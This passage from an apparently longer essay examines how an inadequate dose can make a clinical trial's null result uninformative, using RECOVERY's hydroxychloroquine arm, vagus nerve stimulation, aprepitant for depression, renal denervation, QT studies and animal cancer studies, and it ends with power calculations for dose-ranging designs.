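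In *Office of Clinical Pharmacology Consult Review*, FDA pharmacologists Bergman, Fan and colleagues (2020) identified a flaw in this comparison. Yao and colleagues had compared the drug's level inside lung cells with its level outside laboratory cells. Most of the drug in lung tissue sits inside cells, trapped in small acidic compartments where it can be up to 1,000 times as concentrated as outside. But the EC50 of 0.72 μM was the concentration in the fluid around the laboratory cells, which had accumulated the drug too. When Bergman and colleagues compared the levels outside the cells in both places, the lung level was only 0.11 to 0.34 times the EC50, which corresponds to between 10% and 25% of the maximum effect. With a higher EC50 from another laboratory, the effect was below 6% of the maximum.

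Wolowich and Kwon also criticised the lung model, in *simulation of drug in the lung can be misleading*, because it ignored how much of the drug is trapped in these compartments. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2020) answered in *Reply to Wolowich and Kwon* that they had meant to help doctors in China choose safe doses and had never concluded that the drug would work in patients. They also cited new data showing that the drug built up in the lungs of monkeys. It probably builds up in human lungs too, but this would support the comparison only if lung cells accumulate much more of the drug than the laboratory cells did. Bergman and colleagues' result depends on their assumption that both kinds of cell accumulate it to a similar degree.

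More mundane mistakes also affected doses. Bergman and colleagues traced several overestimates to an older study that had spun its blood samples too slowly to remove the platelets, which contain a lot of the drug. Its "plasma" levels were as high as other studies' whole-blood levels, so teams that used them would have overestimated the plasma level a small dose produces. White and colleagues found 49 treatment regimens for the two drugs in a trial registry, but the amount of active base was stated explicitly for only six. A 200 mg hydroxychloroquine tablet contains 155 mg of base, so confusing the two figures changes the dose by more than a fifth.

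RECOVERY did not use the rat lung ratio, and its doses were higher than those the FDA team checked. *Connecting hydroxychloroquine in vitro antiviral activity to in vivo concentration* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the FDA analysis, covers regimens of up to 1,200 mg on the first day and 400 mg a day after that. A full course in RECOVERY came to nearly twice as much. Doubling the FDA team's most favourable figure gives a lung level of about 0.7 times the EC50, which would produce about 40% of the maximum effect. This rough estimate suggests that, at best, the drug partly suppressed the virus in RECOVERY's patients.

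#### What the deaths showed

Within 28 days, 421 of 1,561 patients on hydroxychloroquine had died (27.0%), compared with 790 of 3,155 on usual care (25.0%). The death rate was 1.09 times as high with the drug, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.23, so a relative reduction in deaths of more than 3% is very unlikely. Patients on the drug were also less likely to leave hospital alive within 28 days.

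Even if RECOVERY's dose was too low to stop the virus, as the FDA analysis suggests, the null result is still evidence against the drug claim, that the drug helps at some dose patients can take. The dose was close to the highest that patients could safely take, so if any usable dose worked, this one probably would have. In a Brazilian trial described in *Current COVID-19 treatments*, 16 of 41 patients on a high dose of chloroquine died within 13 days, compared with 6 of 40 on a lower dose. RECOVERY's maintenance dose was about half of that high dose, so there was some room to raise it safely, but not much. If no safe oral dose could reach an effective level, as Bergman and colleagues thought likely, then the drug claim is false for these patients, and RECOVERY's result is what we would expect.

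The RECOVERY trial was informative even though the calculation behind its dose was shaky, because Horby and colleagues had aimed for the highest safe level instead of the lowest level that the model predicted would be effective. Yao and colleagues had recommended 800 mg on the first day and 400 mg a day for the next four days. If RECOVERY had used that regimen, critics could fairly have said that a larger dose might have worked.

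The claim that stopping the virus in this way would help patients is still largely untested. RECOVERY collected no laboratory measurements, so it has no evidence of target engagement. Bergman and colleagues suggested delivering the drug directly to the lungs to get more of it where it is needed. In the hamster study, hydroxychloroquine had no effect on the virus, and among the 14 animals with measured drug levels, those with more drug in their blood did not have less virus. But these levels were similar to those in patients, so the study does not show what a much higher level would do.

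Timing is part of the dose too, and half of RECOVERY's patients had been ill for nine days or more when they joined. Those who joined within a week of their first symptoms did no better on hydroxychloroquine, with a death rate 1.10 times as high as on usual care. Horby and colleagues still limited their conclusion to hospital patients. *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine* describes a trial in people treated outside hospital. In that trial, 7 of 190 people on the drug were admitted or died, compared with 6 of 194 on usual care. Those numbers are too small to show whether earlier treatment helps.

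Other trials add less independent evidence than would be expected from their number. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* combined 28 trials and reports that two of them, RECOVERY and the World Health Organization's SOLIDARITY trial, dominate the results for hydroxychloroquine. Both used the same regimen, so any fault in it would affect both.

### From animals to patients: vagus nerve stimulation

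The vagus nerve slows the heart and counteracts the sympathetic nervous system, whose overactivity moxonidine was meant to reduce. Stimulating the nerve had helped animals with heart failure, so several companies developed implants that stimulate it in patients through an electrode around the nerve in the neck. Doctors increase the current over several weeks until it reaches a target or the patient can't tolerate any more. The current can irritate the throat and affect the voice, and the highest current patients will tolerate may be far below what the animal results suggest is needed.

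*Stimulating ideas for heart regeneration*, a review, reports that the average stimulation current reached 4.3 mA in eight patients with an implant called CardioFit and 4.1 mA in a follow-up study of 32 patients. In the follow-up study, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat rose from 22% to 29%, according to *Multifactorial Benefits of Chronic Vagus Nerve Stimulation on Autonomic Function*. These early results were encouraging, but neither study had a control group.

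The NECTAR-HF trial, which used a different implant, then compared real with sham stimulation in 96 patients. *Autonomic Modulation for Cardiovascular Disease* gives its proposed target as 4 mA, but most patients never reached their set level because of side effects. *Vagal stimulation in heart failure* reports an average current of 1.4 mA after four weeks of increases, about a third of the target. After six months, heart size and pumping ability had not changed. Patients reported a better quality of life, but those who could feel the stimulation may have guessed their group.

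The value of d should depend on the 1.4 mA that patients actually received, but someone who read only the trial's plan would judge the dose as if they had received 4 mA. Because a nerve fibre fires only when the current passes a threshold, about a third of the intended current may have much less than a third of the effect.

The dose depends on the current, the number of pulses per second, and the direction in which the signals travel along the nerve. The INOVATE-HF trial tested CardioFit in 707 patients, using a strong current but few pulses per second. *Chronic vagus nerve stimulation in patients with heart failure* describes a third study, ANTHEM-HF, which used a moderate current and had no untreated group.

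| Study | Patients | Comparison | Average current | Pulses per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANTHEM-HF | 60 | None | 2.0 mA | 10 | Pumping improved |
| NECTAR-HF | 96 | Sham | 1.4 mA | 20 | No change in the heart |
| INOVATE-HF | 707 | Usual treatment | High (4.1 mA in the earlier CardioFit study) | 1–2 | No reduction in deaths or worsening heart failure; quality of life improved |

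Which of these trials used the highest dose depends on how dose is measured. NECTAR-HF had the weakest pulses, but its current multiplied by the number of pulses per second was the highest, at 28, compared with 20 for ANTHEM-HF and between 4 and 8 for INOVATE-HF. *Autonomic Modulation for Cardiovascular Disease* reports the hypothesis that NECTAR-HF's weak, rapid pulses mainly activated fibres that carry signals to the brain rather than those that run to the heart. If so, the treatment hardly reached its target.

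INOVATE-HF makes it harder to blame NECTAR-HF's failure on weak current alone. It used a strong current and an electrode designed to favour the fibres that run to the heart. Yet Gold and colleagues reported in 2016 that 30.3% of the stimulated patients died or had worsening heart failure, compared with 25.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Stimulated patients did report a better quality of life and walked further in six minutes, but the trial had no sham group, so their expectations may explain these improvements. Together, the two null results are more informative than two failures at the same setting would be, because they cover different parts of the range of intensities, but neither covers the middle, where ANTHEM-HF reported its improvement.

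A larger follow-up to ANTHEM-HF should have filled that gap. *A Review of Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Disease* reports that the trial randomised 533 patients, but that its sponsor stopped it early for undisclosed reasons and has not published the incomplete results.

NECTAR-HF and RECOVERY both used about the highest intensity or dose their patients could safely tolerate, but their null results should be read differently. RECOVERY's limit came from the drug itself. NECTAR-HF's limit came from one combination of electrode and pulse rate, and CardioFit patients tolerated nearly three times the current. The NECTAR-HF result is therefore evidence against that implant at those settings, but only weak evidence against vagus nerve stimulation in general.

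### How often is the dose at fault?

Even trials designed to find the right dose often miss it. ICH wrote in 1994 that it was "all too common" to discover at the end of such a trial that every dose had been too high, or that none had been high enough. Large trials that aim to prevent deaths or heart attacks have usually tested a single dose, because each extra dose requires many more patients.

ICH also described a common way of choosing too high a dose. Investigators raise the dose step by step while patients improve over time, as many would have anyway, and then attribute the improvement to the highest dose. The first AIDS drug, zidovudine, reached the market at a high dose, and later studies found that lower doses worked as well and were much easier to tolerate. ICH considered the initial use of a high dose acceptable in an emergency.

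In *Can the flow of medicines be improved?* (2012), Morgan and colleagues reviewed 44 of Pfizer's phase II programmes, the mid-sized trials that first test whether a drug works in patients. In 43% of them, they could not conclude whether the mechanism had been adequately tested. In *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (2014), Sacks and colleagues at the FDA examined 302 applications for new drugs between 2000 and 2012. The agency turned down 151 at the first attempt, and uncertainty about the dose was among the reasons for 24 of these rejections (16%).

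Neither figure is the share of null results caused by a poor dose. Pfizer's 43% comes from one company and covers more than dose, because a drug can also reach its target without having the expected effect there. The FDA's 16% covers only drugs that had done well enough for a company to seek approval, and the agency may object to a dose for being too high as well as too low. A drug that failed because its dose was too weak would usually not get that far, so the figure probably understates the problem for null results.

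The Pfizer figure is more relevant for estimating d in an early trial. Pfizer had full access to its own data and still could not tell, in two programmes out of five, whether it had tested the mechanism. An outsider who knows only the dose and the result therefore has little basis for setting d at 0.9.

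## How can a trial show that it could have found an effect?

Investigators can reduce doubt about a dose by planning checks before a study starts. They can measure whether the treatment reached its target, and they can include a positive control to find out whether the study can detect an effect. When looking for harm, they can also give participants a higher dose than any patient will receive. These checks test different things, so a study that passes one may still leave the others unresolved.

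### Measuring whether the drug reached its target

Aprepitant blocks the neurokinin-1 (NK1) receptor, which is activated by a chemical messenger called substance P. The receptor is common in brain regions that regulate mood and the response to stress, and the drug company Merck hoped that blocking it would relieve depression. *Clinical Experience With Substance P Receptor (NK1) Antagonists in Depression* (Krishnan, 2002) describes the first trial, in which 213 outpatients took a placebo, the established antidepressant paroxetine, or 300 mg of aprepitant a day. After six weeks, the aprepitant group had improved about as much as the paroxetine group and 4.3 points more than the placebo group on the Hamilton scale, a standard rating of depression.

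The investigators had chosen 300 mg because a model predicted that it would block more than 90% of the brain's NK1 receptors. Researchers later checked this with positron emission tomography (PET), which detects a radioactive tracer in the body. They used a tracer that binds to NK1 receptors and scanned volunteers before and after two weeks of aprepitant. The tracer cannot bind to a receptor that the drug already occupies, so the fall in signal shows the occupancy, the share of receptors that the drug is blocking. The researchers took the signal from the striatum, which is dense with NK1 receptors, and the background level from the cerebellum, which has none. Measured evidence that a treatment acted on its intended biological target is called target engagement.

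Bergstrom, Hargreaves and colleagues (2004), in *Human positron emission tomography studies of brain neurokinin 1 receptor occupancy*, combined two such studies, of 12 and 4 healthy people. Doses of 100 mg a day or more blocked at least 90% of the receptors, even 24 hours after the last dose. A blood level of about 10 nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL) blocked half of them, and about 100 ng/mL blocked 90%. These figures fit the Emax curve, with occupancy in place of effect:

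occupancy = blood level / (10 + blood level)

At 100 ng/mL, the formula gives 91%. Reaching 99% would take 990 ng/mL, about ten times as much drug in the blood.

The share of receptors a drug occupies can explain why a higher dose adds no benefit. *Imaging Substance P Receptors (NK1) in the Living Human Brain* (Hargreaves, 2002) applied the PET results to earlier trials of aprepitant against nausea from chemotherapy. A first dose of 40 mg, which blocked about 75% of the receptors, gave some protection. A first dose of 125 mg blocked at least 90% and worked considerably better. A first dose of 375 mg worked no better than 125 mg because it blocked essentially the same share.

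Hargreaves, who worked at Merck, also used the scans to interpret null results. Aprepitant had failed in pain trials at doses that had probably blocked most NK1 receptors, so Hargreaves concluded that the receptor is not directly involved in the kinds of pain studied. Without the scans, a supporter of the drug could have argued that the doses were too low.

### Showing that the study could detect an effect

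After the first success in depression, a second trial compared four doses of aprepitant, from 10 to 300 mg a day, with placebo and with fluoxetine, another established antidepressant. Each group had about 125 patients. All the groups, including those on fluoxetine and placebo, improved by similar amounts, even though the aprepitant doses blocked from about 60% to more than 90% of the receptors. Because fluoxetine had done no better than placebo, Krishnan thought the trial allowed no valid conclusion about aprepitant, and noted that about half of all antidepressant trials fail in this way. A second NK1 blocker, known only as compound A, also beat placebo in its first trial, but in the next one neither it nor paroxetine did.

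These two trials lacked assay sensitivity, the ability to tell a better treatment from a worse one. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) explains that a trial demonstrates this ability when it finds one treatment better than another. If a trial fails to show superiority, the drug may be ineffective or the trial may have been unable to detect its effect, and the result alone cannot distinguish between the two.

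For some diseases, past experience can show that a trial could have found an effect. In many infections, cure rates are far higher with an effective antibiotic than without one, so a competent trial will almost certainly detect a good drug. The FDA warns that this does not hold for depression, anxiety, dementia, angina and several other conditions, in which drugs known to work often fail to beat placebo even in well-run trials. The placebo group may improve a great deal, or the drug's effect may be small or variable. Investigators studying these conditions therefore need both a placebo group and a positive control in the trial itself.

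We can use the formula for a null result to calculate how much more informative a positive control makes it. Suppose a drug has a 30% chance of working and its dose is certainly adequate. Suppose also that half of all trials in this disease cannot detect any drug's effect, while the others have 90% power. Without a positive control, a null result lowers the chance that the drug works only to 19%. If a positive control succeeds, we can treat the trial as one of the sensitive ones, and the chance falls to 4%. If the control fails, the chance stays close to 30%. A control can also succeed or fail by luck, so the real difference between these results is somewhat smaller.

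Merck then ran five larger trials of aprepitant, each lasting eight weeks with about 150 patients per group (Keller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2006, *Lack of Efficacy of the Substance P (Neurokinin1 Receptor) Antagonist Aprepitant*). All five compared 160 mg of aprepitant with placebo, and three also included 80 mg of aprepitant and, as a positive control, 20 mg of paroxetine. Neither dose of aprepitant was significantly better than placebo in any trial, but this time the positive control was, in all three trials that included it. *Aprepitant gegen Depression unwirksam*, a German congress report (Oberpichler-Schwenk, 2005), says that in one of these three, paroxetine beat placebo by 2.9 points on the Hamilton scale, while aprepitant beat it by 0.1 points at the higher dose and 0.4 at the lower.

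A PET study of the same dosing regimens in healthy people found continuously high blockade of NK1 receptors. Keller and colleagues concluded that aprepitant was not an effective treatment for depression, and that the results did not support treating depression by blocking NK1 receptors. Because there was evidence that the drug blocked its target at these doses, and the positive control worked, this was much stronger evidence than most null results provide.

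### How much blockade is enough?

Paroxetine, the positive control, would have beaten placebo whether 160 mg of aprepitant was ample or far too little, so its success does not show that the aprepitant dose was right. Likewise, when a reference model serves as the positive control in an AI evaluation, its success does not show that the intervention being tested was applied at the right intensity. Only the PET scans supported aprepitant's dose, and critics later argued that the scans had been misread.

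Rupniak and Kramer (2017), in *NK1 receptor antagonists for depression*, point out that aprepitant first worked at 300 mg a day, but the large trials used 80 and 160 mg of a new formulation that the body was meant to absorb better. Merck may not have shown that these doses helped depressed patients before the large trials began, and key data comparing the formulations remain unpublished. Rupniak and Kramer also argue that occupying about 90% of NK1 receptors is not enough, because later studies of other NK1 blockers suggest that treating depression requires close to 100%. Kramer had a stake in the matter as first author of the report on the original positive trial.

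Researchers proposed the higher threshold after aprepitant had failed, according to the review *Experimental medication treatment approaches for depression*. While the large trials were still under way, Krishnan (2002) recommended in *Pathophysiology of Depression* finding a dose that consistently blocked more than 90% of the receptors. By that standard, the dose in the large trials was about right.

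Later investigators tested the new threshold with two other NK1 blockers, casopitant and orvepitant. *Results from 2 randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled studies of the novel NK1 receptor* describes the casopitant trials. For orvepitant, a PET study in eight men showed that 30 to 60 mg a day blocked more than 99% of the receptors for at least 24 hours, and two six-week trials then compared the 30 mg and 60 mg doses with placebo. In the table, a larger difference means a greater advantage over placebo on the Hamilton scale.

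| Drug and daily dose | Receptors blocked | Difference from placebo | Positive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aprepitant 300 mg, first trial | Over 90% (predicted) | 4.3 points | Worked |
| Aprepitant 10–300 mg | About 60% to over 90% | None | Failed |
| Aprepitant 80 and 160 mg, five trials | About 90% | Not significant | Worked in all three trials that had one |
| Casopitant 30 and 80 mg | Nearly all at the higher dose | 2.7 points at 80 mg; not significant at 30 mg | None |
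| Casopitant 120 mg | Nearly all | 1.7 points, not significant | Failed |
| Orvepitant 30 and 60 mg, 328 patients | Over 99% | 2.4 and 2.9 points | None |
| Orvepitant 30 and 60 mg, 345 patients | Over 99% | 1.7 and 0.8 points, not significant | None |

The orvepitant investigators concluded that full, long-lasting blockade may be an effective treatment for depression. One trial was positive and the other null, but their results are compatible. Averaging them, with more weight on the more precise estimates, gives an advantage over placebo of about 2.0 points at 30 mg and 1.8 points at 60 mg, and neither 95% confidence interval includes zero. The null trial had no positive control, so it may have been one of the many antidepressant trials that cannot detect an effective drug.

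Two of the four trials with nearly complete blockade were positive, which is about what we would expect from an ordinary antidepressant. None of the four had a positive control that worked. A trial with both nearly complete blockade and a working positive control, probably of orvepitant against paroxetine and placebo, would therefore have been more informative than any of the existing ones.

It is also uncertain how far the aprepitant patients fell short of complete blockade. A later PET study found that a single 150 mg infusion of a compound that the body converts to aprepitant still blocked 100% of the receptors a day later. An infusion delivers more of a drug to the blood than the same dose in a capsule, but the PET result still makes it less obvious that 160 mg a day by mouth was too little. In another trial, 200 mg of aprepitant plus paroxetine worked no better than paroxetine alone.

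There is no general rule for how much occupancy is adequate. *The utility of PET imaging in depression* puts the threshold for common antidepressants such as paroxetine at 70–80% of their own target, the serotonin transporter. Even for the same receptor and complaint, the threshold may vary with the drug. *Netupitant versus aprepitant* suggests that netupitant, another NK1 blocker, controls nausea at about 50% occupancy, while aprepitant may need more than 90% for its full effect. Researchers can use a PET scan to measure how much of the target a drug has blocked, but they can learn how much blocking an illness requires only from patients' responses.

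Suppose that, before the five large trials, experts gave NK1 blockade a 50% chance of working against depression. Let d be the probability that the dose was adequate. If the PET results had persuaded the experts that d was 0.8, the five null results would have lowered the chance that NK1 blockade works to about 17%. If d was 0.5, the chance would have fallen only to about 33%. Keller and colleagues were right to give up on aprepitant at these doses, but their doubts about NK1 blockade in general depended on 90% receptor occupancy being enough.

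### Renal denervation without a check on the nerves

Nerves in the walls of the arteries to the kidneys help raise blood pressure. In renal denervation, a doctor threads a catheter into these arteries and destroys the nerves. The original method used radiofrequency energy to burn small spots through the artery wall. Early studies reported large and lasting falls in blood pressure.

SYMPLICITY HTN-3 then compared the procedure with a sham version in 535 patients whose blood pressure had stayed high despite several drugs. According to *An Update on Refractory Hypertension*, systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) measured in the clinic fell by 14.1 mmHg after denervation and 11.7 mmHg after the sham procedure. The trial was designed to show an advantage of more than 5 mmHg. The observed difference was 2.4 mmHg, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.9 mmHg in favour of denervation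 to 2.1 mmHg in favour of the sham. The American College of Cardiology's *Renal Denervation in Patients With Uncontrolled Hypertension* (2014) also gives an adjusted difference of 4.1 mmHg, with an interval from 8.4 mmHg in favour of denervation to 0.2 mmHg in favour of the sham.

The sham group strengthened the trial by showing that most of the fall had nothing to do with the nerves, but a sham group cannot show whether the real procedure destroyed its target. *An Update on Refractory Hypertension* reports that only 6% of patients had burns in all four quadrants of the artery wall on both sides of the body. The nerves surround the artery, so a doctor who misses a quadrant may leave many of them intact. In animals, burning all four quadrants lowered the kidney's level of norepinephrine, the nerves' chemical messenger.

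Kandzari, Bhatt and colleagues (2014), in *Predictors of blood pressure response in the SYMPLICITY HTN-3 trial*, looked for reasons why the trial failed. According to the Thai Hypertension Society's statement, *2022 Renal denervation therapy for the treatment of hypertension*, they found that clinic blood pressure, compared with the sham group, was 14 mmHg lower in patients who had more than 14 burns but 12 mmHg higher in patients who had fewer than nine.

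We should be cautious about reading this as a steep dose-response curve. Too weak a treatment should leave patients about where the sham group was, and there is no obvious reason why a few burns would raise blood pressure by 12 mmHg. Chance probably explains part of this rise, or the patients who received few burns differed from the rest, since the trial randomised patients to denervation or sham but not to a number of burns. If such differences can produce a spurious harm of 12 mmHg in patients with few burns, they may also have produced some of the 14 mmHg benefit in patients with many.

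Later trials with sham groups provide better evidence. *Predictors for success in renal denervation* reports that average 24-hour systolic pressure fell by 7.4 mmHg after six months in SPYRAL HTN-ON MED, 5.5 mmHg after three months in SPYRAL HTN-OFF MED and 5 mmHg in RADIANCE-HTN SOLO, which used ultrasound. A fall in treated patients means little by itself, since 24-hour pressure in HTN-3 fell by 6.8 mmHg after denervation and by 4.8 mmHg after the sham. But in RADIANCE-HTN SOLO, daytime pressure fell by at least 5 mmHg in 44 of 64 treated patients and 15 of 58 sham patients, according to *Predictors of blood pressure response to ultrasound renal denervation*. Treated patients were less likely to respond if doctors had left an extra kidney artery untreated, as we would expect if incomplete denervation were the problem.

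These results conflict with HTN-3 less than the headlines suggest. HTN-3's interval for the difference in 24-hour pressure extended to 5.0 mmHg in favour of denervation, so its data were compatible with a benefit slightly smaller than that. The later trials also used different equipment and enrolled different patients, and some took patients off their drugs, so the extent of denervation may explain only part of the improvement. *Early blood pressure outcomes after SPYRAL™ renal denervation* reports that systolic pressure fell by 27 mmHg in patients with more than 20 burns and 10 mmHg in those with fewer, but the study was small and had no control group.

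Testing the nerves directly would be more useful than counting burns. In *Renal Nerve Stimulation Predicted Blood Pressure–Lowering Responses to Percutaneous Renal Denervation*, doctors stimulated the nerves electrically before and after the procedure. Stimulation raises blood pressure while the nerves are intact, so a smaller rise afterwards is evidence of target engagement. Some nerves survived even though the doctors made about 50 burns in each artery, far more than most HTN-3 patients received. In the part of the right artery furthest from the kidney, stimulation after the procedure raised pressure by 15 mmHg in patients who later responded and by 31 mmHg in those who did not. The rise before the procedure did not predict who would respond, which makes it more likely that the responses depended on nerve destruction rather than some trait of the patients. With such a test, the HTN-3 investigators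 could have determined whether denervation had failed to lower blood pressure or most patients had never been denervated.

### Making a negative result count

Before approving a drug, regulators often want a null result on safety, such as a finding that the drug does not disturb the heart's rhythm. A study that misses a real effect could put patients at risk. The FDA points out that a study meant to rule out a harm has the same weakness as a failed efficacy trial, so it should ordinarily include a drug known to cause that harm.

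The thorough QT study applies this principle more fully than almost any other kind of study. The QT interval, measured on an electrocardiogram (ECG), runs from the start of the electrical signal that makes the heart's main chambers contract to the end of their electrical recovery. Some drugs lengthen it, which can lead to torsade de pointes, a dangerous abnormal heart rhythm. Torsade is too rare to count in a small study, so researchers usually give the drug to healthy volunteers and measure the QT interval instead, corrected for heart rate.

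The FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026) sets the threshold of concern at an average lengthening of about 5 milliseconds (ms). To pass, a drug company must show that the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for the drug's largest average effect is below 10 ms. If the estimated effect is 3 ms with a standard error of 2 ms, the upper end is 6.3 ms and the drug passes, but a standard error of 5 ms raises it to 11.2 ms and the drug fails. A small or careless efficacy trial is more likely to give a null result, but under this rule imprecision makes it harder for a company to get the null result it wants.

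#### The positive control

A study can systematically miss an effect and still produce a narrow confidence interval. If technicians read the ECGs badly or record them at the wrong times, a harmful drug may appear to have an effect close to zero, with a narrow interval around it. The positive control, a drug that lengthens the QT interval by a known amount, serves to expose such errors.

In a study of whether a drug lengthens the QT interval, the FDA requires the positive control to meet two conditions. The lower limit of the control's one-sided 95% confidence interval must be above zero, which shows that the study can detect some lengthening. The control must also show that the study can detect an effect as small as 5 ms. It can do this if its lower limit is above 5 ms, or if its average effect is close to 5 ms and its lower limit is above zero.

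A positive control with a very large effect is a poor test of sensitivity, because a study that detects an effect of 20 ms might still miss one of 5 ms. Researchers can instead check whether the study detects the control's effect when it is near the threshold, either before it peaks or as it wears off. The control's effect should also have about its usual size and time course. If a drug that normally adds 10 ms adds only 6 ms, the study may be underestimating the test drug's effect as well. Few efficacy trials examine their positive controls this closely. In the aprepitant trials, for example, paroxetine only had to beat placebo.

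#### A dose above anything patients will receive

A study that can reliably detect a 5 ms effect will still miss a danger that appears only at blood levels higher than those it tested. The FDA therefore defines "high clinical exposure" as the peak blood level patients reach on the largest recommended dose when the factor that raises that level most, such as kidney disease, another drug or a meal, is also present. A supratherapeutic dose takes volunteers above this level.

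Suppose a drug normally reaches 100 ng/mL in the blood, and severe kidney disease doubles this to 200 ng/mL. If a study tests only the normal dose, its positive control may work and the drug may add just 2 ms to the QT interval. That result is informative about most patients, but not about those with severe kidney disease. A study that reaches 400 ng/mL would be informative about them too, because that is twice the high clinical exposure.

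The FDA's October 2026 text allows a trial to omit the positive control if blood levels reach a sufficient multiple of the high clinical exposure, commonly twice. This makes sense if the effect rises with the blood level. If the drug lengthened the QT interval by 5 ms at 200 ng/mL, it should add roughly 10 ms at 400 ng/mL, which a study is much less likely to miss. The company must fit the relation between blood level and QT interval with a model specified in advance, and the ECGs must be as good as in a dedicated study. The data can then come from early trials that raise the dose in steps for other reasons.

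Some drugs can't be tested at twice the high clinical exposure because they are too toxic or because the body stops absorbing more at higher doses. The company can still omit a positive control if the study reached at least the high clinical exposure, but it must add laboratory and animal evidence of low risk and justify not having gone higher.

If a study has neither a positive control nor supporting evidence of this kind, the FDA is reluctant to conclude that the drug has no effect. It accepts only that a drug whose upper limit is below 10 ms is unlikely to have a true average effect as large as 20 ms. The same interval therefore supports a much weaker conclusion when nothing shows that the study could have detected a small effect.

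A high blood level cannot fully replace a positive control, because a drug's effect does not always follow its level in the blood. The FDA mentions drugs that build up in heart muscle or change how cells make and transport proteins. With these drugs, the QT interval may lengthen only after the blood level has peaked. A short study at twice the usual exposure could miss this delayed effect. A study with a fast-acting positive control could also miss it, because the control shows only that the study can detect effects with similar timing.

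### How high to go in animal cancer studies

Regulators want evidence that many drugs do not cause cancer before approving them. Companies give rats and mice the drug for much of their lives and count the tumours. If the dose is too low, the animals may stay healthy even though the drug is a carcinogen. If the dose is too high, it may disrupt their bodies so much that any tumours are poor evidence of the risk to people.

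ICH's *Dose Selection for Carcinogenicity Studies of Pharmaceuticals* (2008) offers several ways to choose the top dose. The traditional choice is the maximum tolerated dose, which researchers predict from a 90-day study will cause only minimal toxicity, such as weight gain up to 10% lower than in untreated animals. Companies can instead choose a dose that gives the animals at least 25 times the exposure of patients on the highest recommended dose, measured as the drug's total level in the blood over time. They can also set the top dose where the animals absorb no more of the drug, where its intended action (such as lowering blood pressure) becomes dangerous, or where the drug makes up 5% of the diet.

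The maximum tolerated dose does not guarantee a high exposure, because rats can be more sensitive than people to a drug's other toxic effects or can clear it from the blood faster. ICH reviewed 35 studies that had used this dose and had suitable data from rats and people. In about a third of them, the rats had no more exposure than patients did, and in another third they had between one and ten times as much. A clean result at this dose may therefore provide little or no safety margin.

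ICH chose the multiple of 25 partly by looking at drugs already known or thought likely to cause cancer in people. Phenacetin, a painkiller, caused tumours in rats at about 15 times the human exposure. For most of the others, ICH estimated exposure from the dose and body surface area, and a ratio of 10 or more was enough to detect their carcinogenicity. These positive controls from past studies show that testing animals at 25 times the human exposure would probably have revealed known carcinogens, but they don't show that any particular new study was sensitive.

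For drugs that patients take at no more than 500 mg a day, ICH also caps the dose given to animals at 1,500 mg per kilogram of body weight a day. It had considered a cap of 1,000 mg, but a review of nearly 900 studies in the FDA's records showed that studies limited to that dose could miss tumours. About 20 of the studies had used 1,000 mg or more, and about ten of these found tumours. In seven, the tumours appeared only at 1,000 mg or above. The animals should still have at least ten times the exposure of patients, so the 1,500 mg cap does not apply automatically.

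The usual margin for a QT study is only two, but that study measures the effect of interest directly in people. A cancer study needs a larger margin because it has to extrapolate from rodents to people, and from a limited number of animals to what may be millions of patients. ICH calls its multiple of 25 pragmatic and admits that there is no validated scientific basis for comparing cancer risk across species by blood levels. However, the multiple does define in advance what dose is high enough. ICH does not consider tumours a likely risk to patients if they appear only in animals with more than 25 times the human exposure, so if a study finds no tumours at that level, a critic cannot simply demand a higher dose.

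## What does testing several doses add?

Investigators testing whether a new drug benefits patients rarely have an agreed standard for how high a dose is high enough, and their best guess may be several times too low or too high. To guard against a wrong guess, they can use dose-ranging, which means testing several doses in one study, all chosen before it starts. The drawback is that each dose gets fewer patients. Testers of AI models may similarly run the same task at several token budgets.

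### The parallel dose-response trial

In the usual design, investigators randomly assign each patient to placebo or to one of several fixed doses. Patients can start on their final dose or work up to it on a set schedule, and they stay on it long enough for the full effect to appear. ICH asks for at least two doses besides placebo, preferably more, over as wide a range as is safe and practical. A wide range matters most when there is no biological measurement, such as receptor occupancy, to help estimate the right dose early on.

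A trial without a placebo group can still show that a drug works, because if patients do better on higher doses, the drug must be doing something. But if patients do equally well on every dose, investigators can't tell without a placebo group whether all the doses worked fully or none worked at all. With a placebo group, they can tell whether patients on every dose did much better than those on placebo, which means the doses had reached the plateau of the drug's effect, or no better, which is a null result.

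ICH accepts a significant upward trend across all the groups as enough to show an effect, and does not require each dose to differ significantly from the next. However, a company that wants to recommend a low dose must also show that this dose works.

### What 300 patients can detect

Suppose a drug follows the Emax curve, with a maximum effect of 0.5 standard deviations and an ED50 of 25 mg. It produces an effect of 0.14 standard deviations at 10 mg, 0.31 at 40 mg and 0.43 at 160 mg. The investigators have 300 patients and don't know the shape of the curve or any of these values.

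If researchers give 10 mg to 150 patients and placebo to another 150, the standard error of the difference is √(2/150), or 0.115. The expected difference is 1.24 standard errors, so the power is about 24%. If they choose 160 mg instead, the expected difference is 3.74 standard errors and the power is about 96%.

They could also split the patients into four groups of 75, on placebo, 10, 40 and 160 mg. A trend test multiplies each group's average result by a weight and adds up the products. With equal groups, the best weight for a dose is its expected effect minus the average expected effect across all the groups. The average here is 0.22, so the weights are −0.22, −0.08, 0.09 and 0.21. The sum of their squares is 0.107, and the expected result of the test, in standard errors, is

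√(75 × 0.107) = 2.84

This gives a power of about 81%, which is 15 percentage points lower than with the lucky choice of 160 mg alone and 57 points higher than with the unlucky choice of 10 mg alone. A trial of 10 mg alone would need nearly 1,600 patients to reach 81% power, whereas the four-group trial would need about 520 to reach 96%.

Much of the four-group trial's power comes from using every patient in a single test. If the investigators compare only the 160 mg group with placebo, the power is 75%. If they compare each of the three doses with placebo and divide the permitted false-positive rate among the comparisons, the power for 160 mg falls to 60%.

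### Planning for more than one curve

The 81% figure assumes that the weights match the true curve, which nobody knows in advance. MCP-Mod (multiple comparison procedures and modelling) allows for several possible curves. Koenig, Krasnozhon and colleagues (2025) describe and extend the method in *Closed MCP‐Mod for Pairwise Comparisons of Several Doses With a Control*.

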